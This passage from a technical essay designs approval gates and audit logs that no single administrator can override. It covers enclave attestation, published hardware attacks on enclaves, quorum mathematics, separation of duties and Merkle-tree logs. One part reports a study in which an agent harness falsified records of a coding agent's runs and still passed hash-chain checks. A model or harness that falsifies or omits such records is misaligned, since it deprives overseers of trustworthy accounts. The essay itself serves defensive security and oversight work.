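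The enclave receives only what the host passes to it. Signing the approver list prevents the administrator from forging it, but not from withholding a newer version. If each list expires after a day, the administrator can delay an approver's removal by at most a day. The company then has to sign a new list every day, including weekends, or the gate stops working.

The executing service should likewise compute the archive file's hash as it makes the copy and compare the result with the action record, because the enclave may never receive the file itself.

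An enclave that gets the time from its host receives whatever time the administrator has set. Signed time from several outside servers is harder to fake, but the host can delay the reply. The enclave can therefore include a random number in each request and reject any reply that does not contain it. This shows that the reply is no older than the request, but not how long it took to arrive. The executing service should make the final expiry check because its clock is under another operator's control.

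Cryptography cannot prevent an administrator from unplugging the gate. Stopping the gate does not force an approval, provided that the executing service does not act without a permit. Running a second gate at another site prevents one administrator from blocking all approvals, but adds another machine to secure.

On a test system, a tester with the administrator's privileges can change one byte of the program and request the permit key, then try again with a withdrawn release, yesterday's disk and a clock set back by a day. The tester can also try, acting alone, to add a measurement to the key service. All of these attempts should fail, while an unaltered release with two valid approvals should succeed.

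### Whose operators are excluded?

Several large systems are already said to lock out their own operators. They differ in which operators are locked out and in who would have to cooperate to change the software.

Amazon's Nitro System is the hardware and software that runs virtual machines in its cloud. AWS states that nobody, including staff with the highest privileges, can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. For maintenance, staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. They therefore cannot debug a live server, and in rare cases they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate hardware.

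AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to check seven claims about its Nitro System, including that servers run only tested and signed software and that no employee can deploy code directly. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) conclude that the design fully supports all seven. They also report that the system has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, which is unusually strict for a system this large.

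Liguori's announcement, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes NCC's finding that it "found no gaps" in the design that would compromise the claims. The review was narrower than the headline suggests. Redford and Kuan interviewed AWS engineers and read design documents but did no hands-on testing or in-depth code review, and they say explicitly that they cannot confirm that the system matches its design. The assessment also excluded the Nitro hypervisor (the program that separates one virtual machine from another), the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security.

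Customers therefore still have to trust Amazon to have built what it described. More importantly for an approval gate, these claims cover Amazon's staff, while the platform administrator works for the customer. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats keeping out the customer's own staff as a separate task, which requires the customer to configure a machine image that supports attestation. Moving the gate to Nitro would not by itself keep out an administrator who still had a login.

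Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too large for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, PCC servers have no remote shell, interactive debugging or general-purpose logging, and Apple's staff cannot bypass PCC's privacy guarantees even during an outage. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while a server is running.

In PCC, the user's device also checks the server's software. Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in a transparency log, and the device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement appears there. The key service in the archive example makes the same check. Apple could still write and sign a malicious release, but it would have to add the release to the public log before any device would send requests to a server running it.

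Outside researchers can examine the published programs and test them in a simulated server. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious findings. Trail of Bits judged the design far better than many others, although it based this judgment on Apple's announcement. Apple promised to publish each program within 90 days of logging it. For an approval gate, that could be too late, since a malicious release can send out the archive in a few minutes. The gate should run a release only if reviewers have access to it.

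PCC users still trust Apple to design the chips, sign the code and certify the servers. For its newer servers in Google's data centres, Apple has reduced its dependence on any one hardware supplier. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation for the most sensitive components relies on at least two independent vendors and that a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger lists all the hardware. Apple said it was still phasing in these protections during a preview period.

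Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) comes closest to what an approval gate needs, because it separates the people who run the machines from those who decide what the machines may do. Operators run servers with enclaves, while members govern the service by signed votes under voting rules called a constitution.

The default constitution requires a strict majority of members to approve a change. With N members, that is

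⌊N/2⌋ + 1 votes,

or two of three in the archive example. The members vote on new code, new members and changes to the constitution itself. Under the default rules, a vote to permit new code also cancels other open proposals, so nobody can carry over votes that members cast under the old version. As Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* explains, a new machine can join a running service only after the members have approved both its code and the machine.

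If most of the machines running CCF fail, an operator can restart the service from a single copy of its records, possibly an old one. But the recovered service has a new identity, and the members have to vote to open it. Encrypted records stay unreadable until enough members supply their shares of a recovery key. In the archive example, an executing service that trusted only the old identity would reject the recovered enclave's permits, so the administrator could not hide the rollback.

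A company can lose much of this protection through its settings. Besides the default constitution, Microsoft documents one in which an "operating member" may admit new machines and new versions of the code. If one administrator holds that role, they can replace the checking software without the other members' approval, and the new code would still run in an enclave and attest correctly.

Howard and colleagues used TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely, to check how CCF keeps its machines in agreement, and they published the code. Microsoft uses CCF in its own products, such as Azure Confidential Ledger. These are good reasons to take the design seriously, but CCF's developers did most of this checking. CCF also assumes that operators do not deliberately attack its availability.

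| System | Who is excluded | Who checked the claim | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Amazon's staff | NCC Group, from interviews and documents | Amazon's hardware and code, and the customer's own administrators |
| Apple PCC | Apple's operations staff | Outside researchers can inspect the released programs | Apple's chips, signing keys and server certificates |
| Microsoft CCF | Machine operators and any single member, under a suitable constitution | Its developers, with formal methods and open code | The processor maker, the code and a majority of members |

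### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

All of these designs fail if an administrator can read an enclave's memory or forge its attestation. Researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with enough access can do both.

On 30 September 2025, researchers disclosed two physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, as CybersecAsia reported. In both, the attacker fits a small circuit board between a server's memory and its processor. A third attack, TEE.fail, followed in October. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the first two worked only with an older type of memory, DDR4, but TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5 and defeats protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and about three minutes of physical access.

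*TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the processor encrypting identical data at the same memory address the same way every time. Fixing this requires new hardware. An earlier consumer version of Intel's enclaves varied the encryption, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on speed.

DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, exploits a different gap. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) show that the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. Their device makes the server lose new data and continue with the old. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's TDX technology. The attack resembles restoring an old disk, but it happens inside the running machine, where the enclave's counter offers no protection.

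Needing physical access is a real obstacle for a remote thief but a small one for an administrator with a key to the server room. The attack devices are also cheap, at about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $200 for DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Other recent attacks need no physical access. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, lets someone with privileged control of a server interfere with a protected virtual machine on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the attack can recover a private signing key from a single faulty signature. In the archive example, the recovered key could be the permit key.

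In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious operator of an AMD server read protected memory and forge attestations. It succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors. An attacker with that secret can make a chip appear to run any firmware version, including one that fixes the fault, so passing the test f ≥ f_min no longer proves anything about that chip's firmware.

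| Attack | Access needed | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | Intel and AMD consider it outside their threat models; no software fix |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical | Intel considers it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel considers it out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Privileged control of the server | AMD rated it medium severity and released updates from July 2025 |
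| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the server's firmware | AMD released firmware updates |
| Milan key extraction, May 2026 | Software only | AMD patched the first step of the attack |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | Intel and AMD consider it outside their threat models; no simple software fix |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also advised customers to protect their machines physically. That advice may not help a buyer who wants an enclave because they don't trust the machine's operator.

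For the archive gate, a better defence is to run the enclave in a cloud provider's data centre, where the company's administrator has no access to the memory slots or the host firmware. The provider's staff may have that access, but they have no reason to care about request 2041 and no account on the gate. An attack of this kind would then take someone from each organisation, whereas the administrator might manage it alone if the enclave ran in the company's own server room.

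The company should also plan for an enclave failure. The permit should carry the approvers' signatures, and the executing service should verify them if it can. An administrator who steals the permit key would still need the lawyer's signature. Even if the service cannot verify them, the missing signatures would help an auditor detect a forged permit.

### Enclave, HSM or threshold signatures

An HSM can also protect the permit key, and it is simpler than an enclave and better tested for storing keys. Some models require several people to present smart cards before they unlock a key. But once the key is unlocked, an ordinary HSM signs whatever its authorised caller sends, as DigiNotar's did. Some HSMs can run a customer's own checking program inside the hardware, but the company then has to control updates to that program, restored backups and the clock, as it would with an enclave.

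Threshold signatures remove the central key. The company splits the permit key into three shares, one for each approver, so that any two approvers can produce a signature together. Each approver's device computes a partial signature from its own share, and a computer combines the two into one ordinary signature. Nobody ever reassembles the whole key. As with these shares, too few of CCF's recovery shares reveal nothing about the secret, but CCF's enclave does reassemble it.

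With this arrangement, an administrator who replaces the software that combines the partial signatures still cannot produce a valid permit without a second approver's contribution. The executing service checks only one signature, which helps when that service is a bank or storage provider that will not adopt a special rule.

Threshold signatures have practical drawbacks. Standard security keys make complete signatures with their own keys, so approvers would need other devices or an app, and some of those would lack the trusted display that exposes a false request. In many schemes, the finished signature does not show which two people signed. The signature scheme also enforces only the quorum, so the executing service must still enforce expiry, single use and the list of actions that need approval.

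| | HSM | Enclave | Threshold signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the permit key is | In one device | In the enclave, and in any key service | Split among the approvers |
| What decides whether to sign | Usually a program outside the device | The measured program | The approvers' devices |
| What one administrator could try | Send the HSM a false request | Restore old state, or attack the hardware | Attack the executing service |
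| Main cost | Protecting every authorised caller | Signed releases, attestation and recovery | Special devices and new shares when approvers change |

If the executing service can verify two ordinary signatures itself, as it could in the archive example, the company doesn't need an enclave or split keys. But someone independent of the platform administrator has to operate that service. An enclave is worth adding when the approval rules are too complex for the executing service to check, or when the same administrator has to run everything.

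## Dividing authority so that no one person can change the rules

Many of the remedies so far move a power from an administrator to a quorum of approvers, who sign new software releases, new keys and any reduction in the number of required signatures. But approvers resign, change jobs and lose their keys, so somebody other than a lone administrator must also be able to change the quorum.

### Two keys, two people

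Saltzer and Schroeder called the general remedy separation of privilege. If a lock needs two keys and different people or organisations hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this principle matters for computers. Banks already used it for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces used it for nuclear weapons.

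In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned the practice of dividing a task among several people into rules for business software. One rule bars people from running a program if they certify it or decide who may run it. Under this rule, the person who edits an approval gate's list of approvers could not also be an approver. The rule alone would not stop an administrator from adding a friend as an approver.

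Control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to document which duties it separates and to set people's access accordingly, as STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* shows. NIST's guidance, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer audits. It also warns that a violation can span several systems. For example, an administrator might have limited rights on the gate but full control of the service that logs the approvers in.

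Control AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve whichever commands the organisation selects (G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces the text). A company that selects the archive copy but forgets the command for adding an approver would comply with the control and still have an override path.

### Fixed roles and checks on each request

A company can separate duties by giving each person one permanent role, so that, for instance, no one is both a platform administrator and an approver. An inspector can check this by comparing the list of administrators with the list of approvers. But a small company may not have enough staff to fill every role.

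The alternative is to check each request as it is made. The security engineer may then both request and approve archive copies, as long as they never approve their own requests. Nash and Poland call this dynamic separation of duty. They describe a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions this way, although it met neither the US government's criteria for secure computers nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

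A check on each request works only if the software knows which accounts belong to the same person. Stripe treats a key that belongs to an AI agent as independent of the account's administrator. On an account with one user, that user can therefore approve the agent's requests, including any they told the agent to make. A gate that must resist administrators should attribute an agent's request to everyone who can instruct the agent.

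The archive gate needs separate permanent roles for administering it, approving copies and reviewing the log. For each request, the software should also check that no approver made the request or stands to receive the data. If the outside auditor held an approver's key, for example, the auditor could not use it to approve a copy to the auditor's own storage.

### Where the chain of rule changes ends

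To find override paths, a team traces each rule to whoever can change it, and then to whoever can change who has that power. Saltzer and Schroeder described two ways to organise this chain. Under hierarchical control, a higher list determines who can change each access control list, up to a list that a system administrator controls. This lets a manager step in when a colleague is ill, but nothing restrains the administrator. Under self control, each list names the people who may change it. Nobody has power over them, but nobody can change the list while they are all away.

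A root quorum is a group of several people who share the highest authority over the gate's rules. Its members' signatures can change any of those rules, including the rules about the root quorum itself, so the system needs no higher authority.

Let q be the number of signatures an action needs and r the number needed to change the rules for that action. Anyone who can rewrite the rules can approve the action, so an attacker needs at most

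min(q, r)

signatures. If one signature is enough to add an approver, the archive copy is no safer with a quorum of ten than with a quorum of two. The root quorum therefore needs r ≥ q for every action it governs. It makes sense to set r higher still, because a false approval releases one archive, while a false rule change can release all later ones.

Suppose the archive gate has five root members: the three approvers, a board member and an outside lawyer. Three of them must sign any change. Let Cₜ be the current configuration, which contains the approver list, the quorum, the permitted software releases and the root members' public keys. The enforcement point accepts a new configuration Cₜ₊₁ only if

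at least 3 valid signatures over H(Cₜ₊₁) exist under the root keys in Cₜ, and

7 days have passed since all five members received notice of Cₜ₊₁.

The new configuration also includes H(Cₜ), so nobody can bring back an old configuration by reusing its signatures.

The delay protects against a false change that somebody gets signed by deceiving three members or stealing their devices. During the week, any member can stop the change. A dishonest member could use this veto to avoid being removed, so it should not apply to a change that only removes the member who objects. The drawback of the delay is that a new approver has to wait a week before signing anything.

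Saltzer and Schroeder suggested similar checks on powerful users, in which a system could log a change, hold it for a day, or wait until a second person requests the same change. They found the idea poorly developed in the systems of 1975. Privy, which supplies cryptocurrency wallets to app developers, now lets a quorum of team members own a policy, which no one can update until enough of them approve. A buyer still needs to find out who can change the quorum's membership.

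The archive example still has two weak points. The first is the initial configuration. No earlier configuration governs it, so whoever installs it could choose all five root keys. Each member should compare the installed configuration's hash with their own copy on the first day. The second is the executing service. The organisation that operates it holds the storage credential and could make the copy without a permit, so it needs its own two-person rule.

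To test the root quorum, a tester with the platform administrator's privileges tries to install a configuration with two signatures, one with three signatures before the one-week wait ends, and an old configuration. All three attempts should fail. The team also checks that the notices reach all five members by a route the administrator cannot block.

### The key at the root of the internet's names

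Divided authority already protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered a DNS answer, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names, operates this key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by a community representative who takes part in the key ceremonies, reports that the hardware security modules (HSMs) that hold the key never connect to a network.

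ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from four roles to use the key:

| Step | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Reach the HSMs and the material that activates them | One of two people who control the first safe, and one of two who control the second |
| Activate an HSM | Three of seven crypto officers, who hold physical keys to safe-deposit boxes |

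Nobody may hold more than one of these roles. Five of seven other people must bring their shares to rebuild the master key that encrypts the stored keys.

The ceremony administrator has the most administrative power but can do little alone. Opening each deposit box requires both the administrator's guard key and an officer's own key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). The administrator also may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness.

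ICANN puts the chance of finding a full set of colluders at less than one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The claim is easy to check for the seven people in the table. The chance that at least one of two safe controllers is dishonest is 0.0975, and the chance that at least three of seven officers are is about 0.0038. With one administrator and one witness on duty, the result is

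0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975² × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000009.

With the officers alone, the risk would be nearly 4 in 1,000, so the other roles provide most of the protection. The calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of the others', which is doubtful for people with the same employer.

Participants also make some rule changes at the ceremonies. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year, at which participants can replace officers and hardware. At a ceremony in February 2025, for example, they replaced two officers and signed the next set of operational keys.

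The written rules are less well protected. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate may amend the practice statement, and it alone decides which amendments are important enough to need advance notice. It can make even an important amendment immediately to stop a security breach. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the same committee approves and documents any deviation from that policy. The committee therefore has final authority. The physical locks slow it down, because it cannot open a safe by rewriting a document, but the staff who control the safes might follow its new instructions.

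Replacing the root key itself involves a long delay and public notice. IANA published the new key in January 2025 and scheduled the switch for 11 October 2026, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that most of the computers that check DNS signatures add a new key only after seeing and validating it for 30 days. Those computers belong to many organisations, so ICANN cannot shorten the wait. An approval gate could copy this by having the executing service, which has a separate operator, enforce the seven-day delay.

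These precautions are expensive. IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it unused because its HSMs had reached the end of their supported life, and it started again on another vendor's hardware. An archive gate doesn't need a seven-person ceremony in a vault, but a company should budget for replacement hardware and regular meetings of the root members.

### How much protection a quorum gives

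Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises any one approver during a year. If the approvers are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least m of n is

Q(m, n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers are available, with p replaced by the chance of reaching each one. The table uses 0.02 for compromise and 0.9 for availability. Both numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for approval gates.

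| Quorum | Risk of a forced approval | Enough approvers available | Risk if one administrator can reset every device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.030 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0004 | 81% | 0.010 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0012 | 97.2% | 0.011 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 99.1% | 0.010 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.016 | Over 99.9% | 0.026 |

Requiring approval from any two of three people is safer than relying on a single approver, and the approval is easier to get. Requiring three of five improves on both counts, but it means training and equipping two more people and interrupting one more person for each request.

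In the bottom row, the company still requires two signatures but has enrolled seven more approvers. An attacker now has ten targets, and the risk is nearly 14 times as high as with two of three. Adding an approver therefore weakens the gate unless the number of required signatures also rises, so it should require the root quorum's consent even when everyone trusts the new person.

### When one failure reaches every approver

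The last column adds an administrator who can reset every approver's device. Suppose an attacker compromises this administrator with probability c = 0.01, independently of the approvers. The attacker can then enrol new keys in the approvers' names and sign with them. The total risk becomes

c + (1 − c) × Q(m, n, p).

For two of three, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 0.011. About nine-tenths of that comes from the administrator. Moving to three of five cut the risk by a factor of 15 without the administrator, but now cuts it by only a tenth. Requiring two administrators for each reset would reduce the risk far more. If an attacker compromises each of them independently with probability 0.01, the total risk for two of three falls to about 0.0013.

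Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the reset button is only one source. Another can be the identity provider, a service many companies use to log employees in to all their applications. If the gate relies on this service to identify approvers, one of its administrators may be able to impersonate all three. The company can avoid this by storing the approvers' public keys in the signed configuration, where only the root quorum can change them.

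An IT department that manages the approvers' laptops can also show all of them the same false request by installing software, much as the Bybit thieves did by changing one web page. Signing devices with their own trusted displays help, but an update from their common manufacturer could still affect them all. The company could buy from two manufacturers, but it would then have to support and test two kinds of device.

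Approvers who share no technology can still be linked by reporting lines. If the head of evaluations, the security engineer and the lawyer all depend on one executive for their jobs, pressure from that executive could compromise all three approvals.

To find these connections, the team can list, for each pair of approvers, everyone who could control, impersonate or pressure both. Anyone listed may be able to force the archive copy single-handedly, whatever quorum the formula gives. The team should then test the technical routes by giving a tester that person's privileges.

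### What Anthropic requires of two people

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule, one of the safeguards the company introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The safeguards protect the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run the model without Anthropic's restrictions.

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Access expires automatically. Anthropic expects these controls to make it less likely that one compromised user account exposes the weights.

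Anthropic also tightened its review of software changes in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Developers must sign their changes cryptographically, some changes need additional reviews, and named teams own the critical parts of the code. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which saves time. But a company that wants two people to approve each release of its approval gate should not count a model as one of them, because the administrator who runs the model may be able to change its instructions.

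The two-person rule was designed mainly to stop people other than the employees who use it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes sophisticated non-state attackers as the main target of the company's more than 100 security controls. The scope of these safeguards excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The second authorisation may well stop a dishonest employee too, but Anthropic does not claim that it will.

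Anthropic also does not specify who may edit the list of people who can authorise access, or who may change the software that enforces the rule. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work. Any company with a large security programme would probably have to admit the same, but one of those exceptions could be an override path.

The same safeguards include single sign-on and centrally managed laptops, which are sensible defences against outside thieves. But if the two-person rule relies on them to identify the second person, whoever administers them could give both approvals. Anthropic does not describe how these systems connect, so an outsider cannot tell whether this is possible.

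### Collusion and approval on orders

If two approvers agree to release the archive for money, their valid signatures still meet the quorum, so preventing this requires safeguards other than cryptography.

NIST suggests rotating the duty of authorisation to reduce collusion. Suppose a company has six approvers, two of whom are conspiring. If any two approvers can sign, the conspirators can always release the archive. If the gate instead picks two of the six at random for each request, the chance that it picks both conspirators is

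1 / C(6, 2) = 1/15.

The conspirators could resubmit the request until they draw a pair that suits them, so the gate should keep the same pair for repeated requests. Rotation also slows approvals, because two particular people are both available only 81% of the time under the earlier assumption.

Screening is another partial defence. ICANN checks the employment history, references and financial records of people in trusted roles, and repeats the checks at least every five years. These checks might reveal large debts, but they would not show that two people had agreed to collude.

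Guarding against orders from above requires a different choice of approvers. In the archive example, all three approvers are employees, so even requiring all three to approve would not stop an executive with authority over them.

A better rule is to require one signature from either of two employees and one from either of two outsiders, such as the board member and the outside lawyer. ICANN uses the same pattern for its two safes. An executive who commands both employees still needs an outsider's signature. With the same probabilities as before, enough approvers are available 98% of the time, and the risk of compromise is about 0.0016, slightly higher than for two of three. The company has to pay and train the outsiders, who will know less about the archive and may rely on the employees' account of it. They also have to be independent in practice, unlike a lawyer whose firm depends on the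 executive for most of its income.

The company can run a drill to test whether approvers will resist improper orders. A senior manager tells them to sign a harmless copy that clearly breaks the written policy, and a board member counts how many refuse. The board should promise in writing beforehand that nobody will suffer for refusing, and approvers should know that such drills happen. If most approvers sign, the company has reason to change who holds the keys.

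## Making a forced approval visible in the log

Approvers who refuse improper orders cannot stop an administrator who has found a path that nobody listed. For example, if the cloud engineer forgot to revoke an old storage credential, the administrator could use it to copy the evaluation archive without involving the gate or the approvers. The company may still be able to discover the copying.

### The detection argument

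If the permit key exists only inside the enclave, and the enclave signs a permit only after checking the approvers' signatures, then every properly approved copy has a permit and a forced copy has none. Let E be the set of actions that ran and P the set of actions with a valid permit. The forced actions are

F = E \ P,

the actions in E that are not in P. Finding them takes a comparison of two lists, and the person who makes it doesn't need to know which path the administrator used. Detection can therefore catch an override that the company's inventory missed.

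The argument depends on four conditions.

| Condition | How an administrator could break it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The permit key exists only in the enclave | Extract the key by attacking the processor, then sign a permit | Include the approvers' signatures in the permit, so that a reader can check them too |
| The enclave signs only after a quorum | Install a release or an approver list that accepts fewer signatures | Log every release and configuration, and include their hashes in the permit |
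| Something outside the administrator's control records every effect | Use a route that nobody records, or delete the record | Record at a point that every copy has to pass |
| Someone outside compares the two records | Supply edited versions of both lists | Give the reader each record directly from its source |

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this argument for claims such as "a person approves every external email". In Zhao's model, the company under audit can leave events out of its own records but cannot alter records that an independent party writes. If the independent records show even one action that is not covered by any approval in a complete list, the claim is false in every history that fits the records.

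Proving that nobody forced an approval is much harder. If an auditor's records would look the same whether or not the administrator made one extra copy, the auditor cannot use them to rule out a forced copy, even if they show valid permits for a thousand other copies. The auditor needs a record that would have captured the extra copy.

The list of approvals also has to be complete. In Zhao's worked example, an authorisation server loses an hour of its log during a storage migration, and an email from that hour has no recorded approval. The auditor has to call the result undecidable, because the approval may have been in the lost part of the log. An administrator could hide an override by deleting the permits from the hour when it happened, so the company should investigate every gap in the permit log as a possible override.

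### Protecting the log from the people who run it

The simplest protection is access control, which lets most staff read the log but not change it. But whoever administers those permissions can usually edit the log too.

A hash chain makes edits visible by linking each entry to the one before it. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, the idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Let eᵢ be entry number i. Its hash is

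hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ).

If the administrator changes entry 12, its hash no longer matches and the chain breaks. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier gateway by Kodathala, uses such a chain and reports the first break it finds. But anyone can compute H, so an administrator with write access can recalculate every hash from entry 12 onwards. According to the design's own description, nobody can detect a complete rewrite without a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere.

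A keyed chain adds a secret key to the calculation. The ASU gateway of Kodathala and colleagues uses a message authentication code, so a database engineer without the key cannot recalculate the chain. But the gateway needs the key to write new entries, so an administrator who can read the key from the gateway can rewrite the whole log. An auditor given the key to check the chain could also rewrite the log.

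Schneier and Kelsey developed a forward-secure log, which changes the key after every entry. The machine computes

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

and erases kᵢ. An intruder who takes over just before entry 500 finds k₅₀₀ but cannot work backwards to k₄₉₉, and so cannot alter the first 499 entries without detection. A trusted person keeps the first key elsewhere and uses it to check the log. This is good protection against an intruder who arrives late. It is weaker against an administrator, who may have copied the first key on the day the company installed the system.

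None of these methods lets an outsider check a long log quickly without holding a secret. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the machine keeping the log is untrusted. Auditors check it by repeatedly demanding proof that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with an earlier version. Crosby and Wallach's "history tree" makes both proofs short, and their implementation handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second.

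### Two proofs on a log of seven permits

A history tree is a form of Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. That last hash, the root, commits to every entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a very similar tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Applied to the first seven permits in the archive example, it looks like this:

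```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \       /  \
       g     h     i    j
      / \   / \   / \   |
     a   b c   d e   f  |
     |   | |   | |   |  |
     1   2 3   4 5   6  7
```

The letters a to f and j are hashes of the permits, and every other letter is a hash of the two values below it:

a = H(0, permit 1)

g = H(1, a, b)

root = H(1, k, l).

The 0 and 1 at the start prevent anyone from passing off a combined hash as a log entry. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and the result is called a signed tree head.

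An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For permit 4, the log's operator supplies c, g and l. The auditor then makes four calculations:

1. Hash permit 4 to get d.
2. Combine c and d to get h.
3. Combine g and h to get k.
4. Combine k and l, and compare the result with the signed root.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the log had four permits yesterday, when the auditor saved its root, k, and has seven today. The operator needs to supply only l, and the auditor checks that k and l combine to give today's root. If the administrator had replaced permit 2 overnight, the saved k and l would not combine to give that root. If the log had held three permits yesterday, the operator would need to supply c, d, g and l. The auditor would rebuild the old root from g and c, and the new one from all four.

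These proofs grow slowly with the log. For a million permits, an inclusion proof needs at most

⌈log₂ 1,000,000⌉ = 20 hashes.

An inclusion proof of 20 hashes, at 32 bytes each, takes up 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. The auditor can check either proof on a phone, without downloading the log or holding a secret key.

### Events that never reach the log

These proofs show that nobody has changed the entries in the log, but not that every event has an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees the integrity only of the events it records.

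In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem using a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain to the record and made the harness falsify the record during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 falsified records passed the hash chain check.

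Records can also lose events without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. With one model, replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or for one other.

For permits, the remedy is to allow an action only if its permit has been logged. Laurie and colleagues hoped that browsers would eventually refuse any certificate missing from a log, because issuers would then have to log every certificate. In Sigsum, an open-source log system, the verification software likewise rejects any signature without proof of logging (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). In the archive example, the executing service should refuse any permit without an inclusion proof. An administrator who had stolen the permit key would then have to publish a forged permit before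 using it, and any reader of the log could see that the approvers' signatures were missing.

At the archive gate, the executing service should wait for an inclusion proof before making a copy, because nobody can recall the copy afterwards. Certificate logs let clients first accept a signed timestamp, which is evidence that somebody submitted the certificate, and ask for the inclusion proof later. That is a reasonable compromise for loading web pages quickly.

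If the enclave numbers its permits in sequence, an auditor who finds 41 and 43 but not 42 knows that a permit is missing. Deleting the newest permits leaves no gap, so the enclave should also sign a daily statement of the latest number, even on days without a permit. If the statement gives 43 and the log ends at 41, two permits are missing. Two different permits with number 42 may mean that somebody restarted the enclave from an old disk.

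However, neither precaution reveals the copy that the administrator made with the forgotten credential, because that copy never had a permit.

### Different histories for different readers

transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists three properties that a transparency log should have. Readers can verify that nobody has changed its data, entries are only ever added, and everyone sees the same list. Inclusion and consistency proofs establish the first two, but not the third.

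Suppose the administrator runs the log and has forged permit 42. The administrator shows the executing service a version of the log that includes the forged permit, and shows the auditor a version with a harmless entry in its place. Each version is a valid tree, so each reader's proofs succeed every day. This attack is known as a split view, and because of it, Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party.

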